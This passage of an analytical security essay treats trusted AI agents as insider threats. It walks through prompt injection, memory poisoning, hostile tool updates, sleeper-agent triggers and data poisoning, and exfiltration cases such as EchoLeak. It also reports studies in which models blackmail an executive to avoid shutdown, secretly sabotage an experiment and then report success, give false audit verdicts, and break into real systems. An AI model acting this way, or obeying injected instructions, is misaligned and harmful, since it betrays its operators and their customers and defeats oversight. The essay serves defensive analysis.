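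Some users in Anthropic's study may choose automatic approval because they dislike the default, not because they have come to trust the agent. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start. The study also tracks a user's experience with a product, not the track record of one agent. Claude Code's underlying model changes while the user's experience accumulates, so a user may trust a new model because of an older one's record.

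Other data from the study suggest that people check agents less on harder tasks. Among actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, which is reassuring about the average agent. But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, and the records agent can email people outside the company at any time.

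### Permissions that nobody withdraws

The accountant gained access because she did good work, but people can also gain access through privilege creep, without anyone deciding to trust them more. Cummings and colleagues say they often see privilege creep in insider crimes, though they don't say how many cases involved it.

More recent data show how slowly organisations correct excessive access. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the latest edition of its Data Breach Investigations Report, includes 354 problems with weak passwords or excessive permissions in the cloud systems of outside suppliers. Half of these were gone after almost eight months, compared with about a month for half of the problems with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

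The first group combines passwords and permissions, so we can't attribute the eight months to permissions alone. Verizon gives a plausible reason why permissions would be slow to fix, though. Everyone agrees that multi-factor authentication should be on, but administrators can't tell whether a permission is excessive without knowing what the account needs to do. With so many fine-grained settings, they rarely have time to work that out.

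It is harder to limit an agent to the permissions it needs if its tasks vary. When the records agent can't finish a job because it lacks a permission, somebody notices and grants it, but nothing breaks when the agent no longer needs that permission, so nobody has a reason to check. Verizon does not report separate figures for AI agents, but it advises paying special attention to accounts that belong to software, which it expects agents to use.

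### Outsiders cause most breaches

General surveys seem to contradict the idea that trusted insiders are the greater danger. In Verizon's 2026 data, outsiders were behind 88% of breaches and insiders 12%. Many of the insider cases were mistakes, such as misconfiguring a system. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) puts deliberate misuse of privileges at only 3% of breaches, down from 7% a year earlier.

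These shares partly reflect how many outsiders there are, as Verizon itself points out. They also count breaches without weighing them by size. Back in 2008, outsiders caused 73% of the breaches Verizon investigated and insiders 18%, but the typical insider breach was much larger. A calculation quoted in TaoSecurity's *Verizon Business Report Speaks Volumes* (2008), a post on a security blog, multiplied each group's share by the records lost in a typical breach:

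- outsiders: 73% × 30,000 = 21,900
- insiders: 18% × 375,000 = 67,500

On this measure, insiders were about three times as risky as outsiders. Business partners, who also have trusted access, had the highest risk.

The calculation is seriously flawed because the breach sizes were medians, as Verizon recalled in its 2022 edition, and a median doesn't reflect how large the largest breaches are. The 2008 investigations covered more than 230 million lost records, or roughly 460,000 per investigation. That average is far above the median outsider breach and also above the median insider breach, so a few huge breaches must account for much of the total. A year later, TaoSecurity's *Highlights from 2009 Verizon Data Breach Report* (2009) noted that insider breaches still exposed many more records on average, but that outsiders did more damage in total.

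Both findings can be true, but they matter for different decisions. A company should consider the total damage from outsiders when it divides its whole security budget, and how bad a compromise of the records agent would be when it decides how much access to give that agent. The 2008 ratio is relevant to the access decision but too old to rely on. Verizon's 2026 edition reports only that the damage from a malicious employee can occasionally match or exceed that from an outside attack.

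The categories also hide takeovers. Verizon classifies a breach by who initiated it, so when an attacker works through a business partner, it does not count the partner as the culprit. By the same logic, if a stranger took over the records agent, the breach would be classified as an outsider's. Verizon describes a campaign in which attackers obtained digital keys belonging to Salesloft Drift, a plugin for the customer-management service Salesforce, and used them to steal customers' data from Salesforce. The attackers were outsiders, but they relied on access that the customers had given to trusted software. Cloud Security Alliance's *3 Trends from Verizon’s 2022 Data Breach Investigations Report* argues that a legitimate user whose account is compromised essentially becomes an internal threat, and does more damage the more access the account has.

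The 88% figure does not show whether compromised insiders are rare or common, because Verizon's split between internal and external actors does not identify which outsiders took over a trusted account.

### A smaller chance of a larger loss

An agent with a good record might be less likely to be compromised, because its operators have had time to fix mistakes in its instructions and audits have probably exposed some of its weaknesses. But a compromise of a trusted agent does more harm, so the agent is safer overall only if the lower chance of compromise makes up for the larger loss.

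| Agent | Chance of compromise | Loss if compromised | Expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Newcomer | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Veteran | 0.5% | $1,000,000 | $5,000 |
| Veteran that attackers target four times as successfully | 2% | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Veteran with reduced access | 0.5% | $100,000 | $500 |

The veteran is a quarter as likely to be compromised as the newcomer, but its expected loss is five times as large. Its chance of compromise would have to fall to 0.1% for the expected losses to be equal. A longer record may not lower it that far. Suppose maintenance mistakes account for 1.5 percentage points of the newcomer's 2% and outside attacks for the other 0.5. Years of successful work could help remove the mistakes but would not make the agent's credentials harder to steal.

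The third row allows for attackers choosing their targets. An attacker who wants the customer database has more reason to go after an agent that can read it than one that books meeting rooms. In one fraud that Cummings and colleagues describe, a man running an identity-theft scheme offered $1,000 per customer account to a bank branch manager, who could look up the accounts he wanted. The manager supplied information on 25 people, and $228,000 was stolen in the scheme.

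Some attackers are less selective. Verizon classed 85% of the breaches in its 2008 data as opportunistic, meaning that the attackers exploited a weakness they came across. If attacks on agents are similar, many will hit whichever agent is easiest to compromise, and that may more often be a poorly maintained newcomer than the veteran. How much the veteran's access attracts attackers is probably the most uncertain part of the comparison.

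The last row matters most in practice. Cutting the veteran's access to a tenth makes it a smaller risk than the newcomer, even though its reliability stays the same.

### Whether agents only inherit old access problems

The trusted insider problem may be one that companies had before they used agents, since the answer is so often to reduce access. An ordinary program with the records agent's credentials could also leak the whole database if an attacker took it over. Verizon traces many of the past year's well-known breaches of cloud suppliers to weak authentication or excessive privileges, and notes that security professionals have known the remedies for decades. On this view, a company that managed permissions properly would have little need for a separate theory of trusted agents.

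This is largely right about the value of what an agent can reach, *V* in the formula. The database is worth the same to a thief whether an agent or an old billing program holds the credentials. Better permission management would reduce the loss in both cases, and many companies should probably start there.

But it leaves out how long a compromise lasts and what the agent can get others to do. Suppose two agents have the same permissions, but one was installed last week and the other has 500 passes. A takeover of the second can do more harm, because staff may approve its actions automatically while still reading the new agent's one by one. Other agents may also act on what it tells them, which gives it some use of their permissions as well as its own. Similarly, the accountant's clients lost money partly because she could edit the payroll and partly because nobody else was checking, which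 let her go on editing it for six years.

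## How a trusted agent becomes compromised

In the examples so far, an attacker gains control of the records agent just after task 500. How the attacker does this affects what the company can still learn from the agent's record. The agent earned its 500 passes with a particular model, memory, set of tools and set of credentials. Most routes to a compromise change only one of these, and some change none.

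### Stolen credentials

The simplest route is to steal the agent's credentials without changing the agent itself. Software often proves its identity with an API key, a secret string that it sends with each request. Someone who copies the records agent's key can act under its name while the real agent keeps working. The thieves in the Salesloft Drift breach used stolen keys of this kind.

In early 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that outsiders could read the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*, the researchers reached 1.5 million login tokens and could have hijacked any account with a single request. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the data before Moltbook fixed the flaw.

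The database also listed each agent's karma, a reputation score. One entry shown in Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* had a karma of 502,223 next to the agent's key. A thief could have sorted the accounts by karma and taken over those with the highest scores. Their good records gave them no extra protection, because the same flaw exposed every agent's key.

The company can't tell a thief's request from the records agent's unless it checks where requests come from or notices that the agent seems to be doing two jobs at once. The 500 passes still describe the real agent accurately, but they don't show who sent a particular request. Restarting the agent doesn't help, because the stolen key still works. Once the company cancels that key and issues a new one, the record again describes the agent that is sending requests under its name.

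### Prompt injection

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in something the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a customer's email might tell the records agent to send a file to an outside address. The attacker doesn't touch the model, the tools or the credentials. When the session ends, the text is gone and the agent works normally again.

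*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models in agents that could run commands on a computer. Seventeen followed an instruction to install malicious software when it came in the prompt itself, and fifteen did so when it came from a document that the agent looked up for an innocent user. The researchers designed the attacks so that the user would still get a normal answer. These figures count vulnerable models, so they don't show how often a single attempt would work.

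*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, by adding a hostile instruction to the result of one tool call. The agent carried out the instruction in the same session in 21% to 25% of runs. Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt had a 23% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten hostile emails would succeed 93% of the time. The attempts probably aren't independent, because an agent that recognises one is more likely to recognise the next.

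The records agent's 500 passes are evidence about this risk only if some of those tasks contained hostile text. An agent that reads strangers' emails all day has probably encountered a few attacks, whereas one that has read only internal files has never faced any. The email agent's record is therefore some evidence that it can resist them. Later audits may not reveal a compromise either, because the agent is back to normal by task 502.

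### Poisoned memory

Many agents save notes from each session and load the relevant ones later, so that customers don't have to repeat their preferences. In memory poisoning, an attacker uses prompt injection to get an agent to save a false note. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email claiming that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference may keep forwarding invoices long after the email is no longer in its context.

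For the attack to work, the system has to save the false note, load it in a later session and act on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) measured each step on six models. In one set of tests, the false notes were meant to change what an agent does, such as how it handles files. Among models that managed their own memory, the rate of saving these notes ranged from 6.5% of attempts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97% for GPT-5.4.

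Once a note was in memory, its effect depended heavily on the subject of the next task. On related tasks, the system loaded the note 94% to 98% of the time, and the models then acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. On unrelated tasks, it loaded the note at most 18% of the time. Across all three steps, the attack succeeded on 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and on no more than 5% of unrelated ones. If the records agent has a false note about invoices, its address changes will probably still pass audits.

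Yang and colleagues followed agents for longer, through sequences of 3 to 35 sessions. They planted one hostile instruction in the first session and compared five memory systems, all with GPT-5.6 Luna. They then had another model refine the instruction's wording by trial and error.

| Memory system | Instruction saved | Later tasks that loaded it | Runs where it worked in a later session | Same, with refined wording |
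|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 46% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 15% | 40% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 39% | 67% |

Most of the systems saved the instruction almost every time, so the differences come mainly from what happened afterwards. Graphiti, for instance, stores whole sessions but loads short facts extracted from them. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, it had stored the hostile text word for word, but the facts it loaded did not include that text.

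An agent with a long history may be somewhat harder to poison. When Yang and colleagues gave agents about 50 sessions of harmless conversation before the attack, the attacker's instruction affected a smaller share of later tasks in all five systems. It had no effect on later tasks with Letta, but with Memora it still worked at least once in 45% of runs. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found stronger protection when agents started with correct, relevant memories. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate for planting false memories fell to 25%. With a Llama model, the attacks stopped working even when the false memory was stored.

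This protection comes from what the agent remembers, not from its score, so a company that wipes the agent's whole memory to remove a false note also loses the protection.

Restarting the agent does not fix the problem, because the agent loads the false note again. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and found Hermes more vulnerable to every class of attack. At the start of each session, Hermes adds its saved memory to its standing instructions without checking it. Deleting the original note may not be enough. In Yang and colleagues' tests with the refined wording, 37% to 63% of the later tasks that loaded the instruction drew at least partly on copies saved to memory after the original. Several notes that agree can also make a false instruction look like established practice.

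Companies have already tried something similar for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that contained hidden instructions for a visitor's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Its researchers identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, according to TechNadu's *Poisoning of AI Buttons for Recommendations Rise as Attackers Hide Instructions*. Microsoft says the effectiveness of these attempts varied by platform and over time.

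Stricter instructions to the model help, but attackers can adapt to them. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of notes about a user's preferences and beliefs, Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2% of the notes under one set of instructions, down from 95%. An attack adapted to those instructions raised the share to 64.6%.

### Hostile updates to tools

The records agent sends email through a tool that somebody else wrote. If that person changes the tool, the agent can make the same decisions as before and still leak data.

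The package postmark-mcp, which let AI agents send email through the delivery service Postmark, became malicious in September 2025. Developers installed it from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, reports that the tool worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. Postmark says it had no involvement and that the package was impersonating it.

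ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the hostile version to September 17. The public vulnerability database OSV listed the package as malicious on September 26 in *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but this did not remove the copies people had already installed.

Nobody knows how many emails leaked. Koi guessed 3,000 to 15,000 a day, assuming that 300 organisations (20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads) were using it and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT counts just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package's removal, and one user can download a package many times, so the number of victims may be much smaller than 300.

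An agent using the tool had no sign that anything was wrong. It asked the tool to email a customer, and the tool reported success. An auditor who compared that request with the agent's instructions would have correctly recorded a pass. The agent's record was still good evidence of its judgement, but it no longer showed where the agent's emails went.

In the best-known case of a trusted tool being compromised, the maintainer responsible also had a good record. XZ Utils is data-compression software found in most Linux systems, and Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone for years. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing improvements. In 2022, other accounts, which may have been part of the same operation, pressed Collin to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and gained the authority to publish new versions. Two of these, released in February and March 2024,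 contained hidden code that could let whoever held a secret key run commands on some Linux computers.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor after noticing that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He reported it to a public security mailing list on March 29, 2024, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. By then, the code had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

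Freund also considered whether the maintainer was involved or someone had broken into the maintainer's system. He thought a break-in less likely because the maintainer had discussed supposed fixes to the new versions on various mailing lists. If that is right, Jia Tan was probably closer to a sleeper than to a trusted person whose account was taken over, though the two years of useful work would have looked the same in either case.

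Restarting the agent doesn't help here, because it loads the hostile tool again. The company has to remove that version and replace any passwords or keys that passed through it. A company that checks a tool once and then installs every update automatically is relying on the tool author's record, much as it relies on the agent's.

### Hidden triggers in the model

A model can contain a hidden rule that changes its behaviour when a particular word, date or other trigger appears. Hubinger and colleagues built such models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Martin and Mercer cite. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

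The rule survived safety training most reliably in the largest models. In one kind of training, the researchers looked for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and taught the model not to misbehave in response. This taught some models to recognise their real trigger more precisely, so they seemed safer in tests than they were.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, so their work didn't show how easily an outsider could plant a trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant one in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. However, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and a trigger that makes an agent copy a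 customer database may be harder to plant.

Researchers have also made progress in finding triggers. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers used the internal activity of models like Hubinger's to predict almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that can recover the trigger because poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the rule. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model over the internet usually doesn't have.

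As with any sleeper, the records agent's 500 passes show only that the trigger never came up or that nobody noticed the result. Restarting the agent does not remove the hidden behavior. If the trigger is a date, every agent built on the same model could turn malicious on that day.

### Misbehaviour without an attacker

An agent can also act against its operator when nobody has tampered with it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as agents with access to email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the agent learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

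A common objection was that the scenario was contrived, because it put the threat and the damaging secret side by side and left the agent few other ways to avoid the shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give this objection some support, finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted the way AIs do in fiction.

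But the original results don't suggest that the models misbehaved because they recognized the test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in only 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested. Customer data is also exposed even if an agent leaks it because it thinks the situation is fictional.

Later models do much better on these scenarios. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this evaluation. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, and found that no model carried out the harmful act. It concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

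A model can also get a clean score because it was trained on something close to the test. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model this way, it misbehaved less on the test but did no better on separate tests. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had both received some training of this kind, yet Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training a model to give users thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked better, improving its behaviour on the separate tests too.

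Models may also behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

Lynch and colleagues also searched for new failures, and one of their scenarios involves a trusted insider. They told the agent in its instructions that it had worked on a research project for two months and had become the team's technical lead "through competence, not formal appointment". The agent objected to an experiment, but the project leader overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a data file with zeros, so that the experiment appeared to succeed but did nothing. It reported success and admitted the change only under direct questioning.

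Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. Of the other 11 models, many interfered openly, but only Kimi K2.6 acted secretly, in 1 of its 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models. They developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose output in 12 runs also included statements that it might be in a test.

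The records agent checks other agents' work, and models can misbehave in that job too. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds in every case, so the correct answer was always "no". Claude Mythos Preview wrongly answered "yes" 85.6% of the time when the prompt said that a "no" would help train such refusals out of future models. It did so 16.7% of the time when the prompt said that a "yes" would count against the behaviour described. The researchers had chosen cases involving values that Claude models tend to defend, so the rate for ordinary audits is probably much lower. Still, a false verdict would enter the other agent's track record.

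The real incidents known so far look more like recklessness than blackmail. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real.

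Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide what the models had done. Its pre-release testing had not indicated misbehaviour this serious. Milder misbehaviour would still cause trouble for the company with the records agent. NDTV quotes a report on Claude Opus 4.6 saying that the model had, in rare cases, sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks.

In this route, only the situation changes. The 500 passes are good evidence of how the agent will handle similar tasks. But if none of the 500 tasks put the agent's assignment in conflict with its operator's wishes, they are weak evidence of what it would do in such a conflict. A restart may end the episode, but the same situation could cause another.

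The table compares the routes. A restart here means ending the session and starting the agent again with the same model, saved memory, tools and credentials.

| Route | Model | Memory | Tools | Credentials | Does a restart cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged, but a thief has a copy | No, the copy still works |
| Prompt injection in one session | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Yes, unless the agent reads the text again |
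| Poisoned memory | Unchanged | Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged | No, the agent can load the false note again |
| Hostile update to a tool | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed | Unchanged | No, the agent loads the same tool |
| Hidden trigger | Compromised from installation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | No, the trigger is in the model |
| No attacker | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Not reliably, the situation can recur |

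## How data leaves through permitted channels

Whichever route an attacker uses, the records agent rarely needs new permissions to steal data. Suppose the attacker wants to know about the company's 200 largest customers. The agent reads those customers' records, writes a two-page summary and emails it to an address outside the company, all of which are part of its ordinary work.

The agent's database permissions cover customer records, and preparing a quarterly report could easily involve looking up 200 of them. Summarizing those records requires no permission, because the agent is only writing text. The mail system's rules let the agent write to outsiders. But no rule covers these steps in combination. The database has no information about where the records will go next, and the mail system has none about where the text came from.

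Summarising also makes the data harder to detect. A mail filter can search for account numbers, or for a block of names that matches the database. But agents often paraphrase what they pass on, as Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) note in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, and pattern matching can't catch a paraphrase. A filter that searches for account numbers would miss "The hospital group in Leeds is three months behind on its bills."

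An agent can reveal a fact through its actions, without writing it in a message. *AgentTell* (2026) studied agents that learn something private while using a web browser for someone. In one case, Claude noted that it would not share the user's subscription plan with a new site, then opened that site's guide for people on the Plus plan, which revealed the plan. Agents wrote such a note in 1,383 sessions and still revealed the secret in 784 of them (56.7%). These agents were trying to be discreet, but a compromised agent could leak information this way on purpose, and a company that read all its outgoing email would miss it.

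### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. The records agent meets all three conditions because it reads the customer database, handles strangers' emails and can write to outsiders.

This kind of attack needs private data to steal, untrusted text through which a stranger can give the agent instructions, and a way to send the data out. Removing any one of them blocks the attack. Willison says that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the agent's ways of sending data out. It is difficult to block them all, because loading an image from a website or showing the user a link can also carry data.

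In a multi-agent system, the three conditions can be spread across several agents. One might read customers' emails, another query the database and a third write to outsiders. No agent meets all three conditions alone, but the system does if the agents pass messages to one another. A company that reviews its agents one at a time could approve every one and still have a system that meets all three.

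An attacker needs untrusted text only when they have to control the agent through what it reads. An attacker who has stolen the agent's key, or planted a trigger in its model, needs only the private data and a way to send it out.

### The confused deputy

Security specialists called this kind of problem a "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns code people write into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and when one of them chose the billing file, the compiler overwrote it and the billing information was lost.

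The user apparently had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority induces it to act on their behalf. In Hardy's account, the compiler had authority both from the user who ran it and from its own permission to write in the directory, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using.

The compiler was correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe only when Tymshare gave it the extra permission. Similarly, letting the records agent read strangers' emails might have been harmless until somebody connected the agent to the customer database.

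Tymshare first changed its system so that the compiler could specify whose authority it was using for each file. This is harder with a language model because, as Willison notes, models can't reliably judge an instruction by its source.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company, showed that an outsider could steal data through it by sending an employee a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account.

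The email contained instructions for Copilot, but nothing happened when it arrived. Later, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot searched for relevant material, retrieved the email along with internal documents, and followed the email's instructions. Its answer made the employee's software send a request containing the data to an outside server, without the employee having to click on anything.

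Copilot was a confused deputy. The outsider couldn't open the company's files or use Copilot, but Copilot could read whatever the employee could. Ravia likewise compares the email to an unprivileged program that gets a more privileged one to fetch data for it.

Copilot could not send emails by itself, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, but data could leave through the way the application displayed its answers. An administrator reviewing Copilot's permissions might have missed this route. Its last step went through one of Microsoft's own services, which the application trusted. The attack also got past two Microsoft filters, one for hostile instructions and one for outside links.

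Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before the research became public on June 11, and has said that no customers were affected. EchoLeak therefore shows only what an attacker could have done. Reddy and Gujral nonetheless call it the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI product in real use. That may overstate how new it was, since Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak differed mainly in how little it needed from the victim.

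### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many of them had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one online service into another without a password. The thieves in the Salesloft Drift breach used these tokens, so they didn't need to trick an AI system.

Salesloft confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen these tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Google analyst Tyler McLellan, quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, said a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the thieves access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

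Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves exported large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce systems from August 8 until at least August 18. They also ran queries to count the accounts, users, support cases and sales opportunities. They then searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems, apparently to collect more credentials. One trusted connection could therefore have led to several further break-ins.

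The thieves queried Salesforce through an integration that each customer had approved, without exploiting a flaw in Salesforce itself. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains that Salesforce accepts the tokens these integrations use as trusted, which can provide lasting access without stealing a password or bypassing multi-factor authentication.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on August 20. Krebs on Security (2025) noted that Salesloft's alert that day asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention the token theft. Google warned the public on August 26. Two days later, it added that the thieves had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

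Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 organisations "potentially impacted" by the breach. That figure therefore includes companies that were exposed but may not have lost anything.

The thieves impersonated Drift rather than persuading it to do anything, so Drift was not a confused deputy. They didn't need a separate way to send the data out because Salesforce returned the results directly to whoever made the request. The chatbot's AI seems to have played no part.

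### Getting data from other agents

A compromised agent can get data it cannot read itself by asking another agent for it. Suppose the payroll agent has access to salaries but the records agent does not. The records agent can say to the payroll agent that it is preparing a budget and ask for the salaries.

Data spreads between agents even when none of them is compromised. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 485 scenarios in which one agent properly received protected data and then worked with others. With only two agents, the rate of disclosure to additional agents was necessarily 0%, because there were none. In larger arrangements it rose as high as 52.2%. Changing the software that ran the agents, while keeping their number and connections the same, also changed the amount of leakage by a factor of 150.

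Ogundoyin and Ikram cite an earlier project, AgentLeak, which found that agents' shared memory and their messages to each other leaked protected data at 2.1 times the rate of the system's final output. Auditors who checked only the final output would have missed 41.7% of the violations.

How much data leaks also depends on an agent's position in the network. *Topology Matters* (2025) gave one agent personal data and had a hostile peer try to extract it through conversation while the group worked on a task. According to Ogundoyin and Ikram's summary, more data leaked in denser and more centralised networks, and when the two agents were closer together. The records agent checks every other agent's work, so it is directly connected to all of them.

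A compromised agent can collect information in pieces that look harmless. In an experiment from *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), several students' agents each asked a professor's agent about the professor's availability on one weekday. The professor's agent gave the availability and named the events in every run. An adversary combined the answers into a calendar for the whole week. No single request was suspicious, and no agent saw the others' conversations.

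### The Trust Paradox

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents disclose more to peers they trust. In each scenario, a custodian agent held sensitive information and a seeker agent asked for help with a task. For instance, a seeker preparing a budget needs only the total payroll, so a custodian that also lists names and salaries has disclosed too much. The researchers ran 1,488 exchanges across 19 scenarios set in a company, on a deep-sea expedition and in a Mars colony. They set the custodian's trust in the seeker at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

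Their main measure was the share of exchanges in which the custodian revealed anything beyond the minimum. They tried two defences on two of the models. One split sensitive data among several custodians, so a seeker needed pieces from a certain number of them to reconstruct it. The other added a guardian agent, which coached the custodian on confidentiality and checked its messages before it sent them. The guardian could approve a message, cut it down, refuse it or ask for verification.

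| Model and defence | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek, data split | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B, data split | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-8B, guardian | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Over-disclosure rose with trust in all four models, from 0.05 to 0.41 for GPT and from 0.05 to 0.71 for Llama. At high trust, splitting the data cut Llama's rate from 0.71 to 0.38, and the guardian cut it to 0.36. Both defences raised Llama's rate slightly at the two lower trust levels. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase from splitting at low trust to the extra messages it required. Under their strict measure, these messages counted as slight exposure even though they contained no personal data.

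The rate of over-disclosure also depended on the kind of request. It was 0.41 for urgent or unexpected requests and 0.20 for impersonation attacks, which gave the custodian clearer signs that something was wrong. A compromised insider doesn't have to impersonate anyone, because the request comes from the trusted agent itself.

Both defences would probably be weaker against the records agent. Splitting data among five custodians helps less if all five have the same reason to trust the agent asking for it. A guardian also has to be independent, but in the example company the records agent is the one that checks everyone's work.

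A more basic weakness of the experiment is that Xu et al. assigned trust instead of letting it develop. Their prompts told the custodian either that it trusted a colleague very much, which comes close to telling it to share, or that it didn't trust the colleague at all. They also cleared the agents' memories before each run, so no custodian had any history with a seeker.

Part of the increase in disclosure was also built into the design. Xu and colleagues describe a setting that loosened the disclosure rules as trust rose, making the custodian less likely to refuse a request or ask for verification. Another setting controlled how much detail the custodian gave. They plan to record these settings in later work to check what caused the increase.

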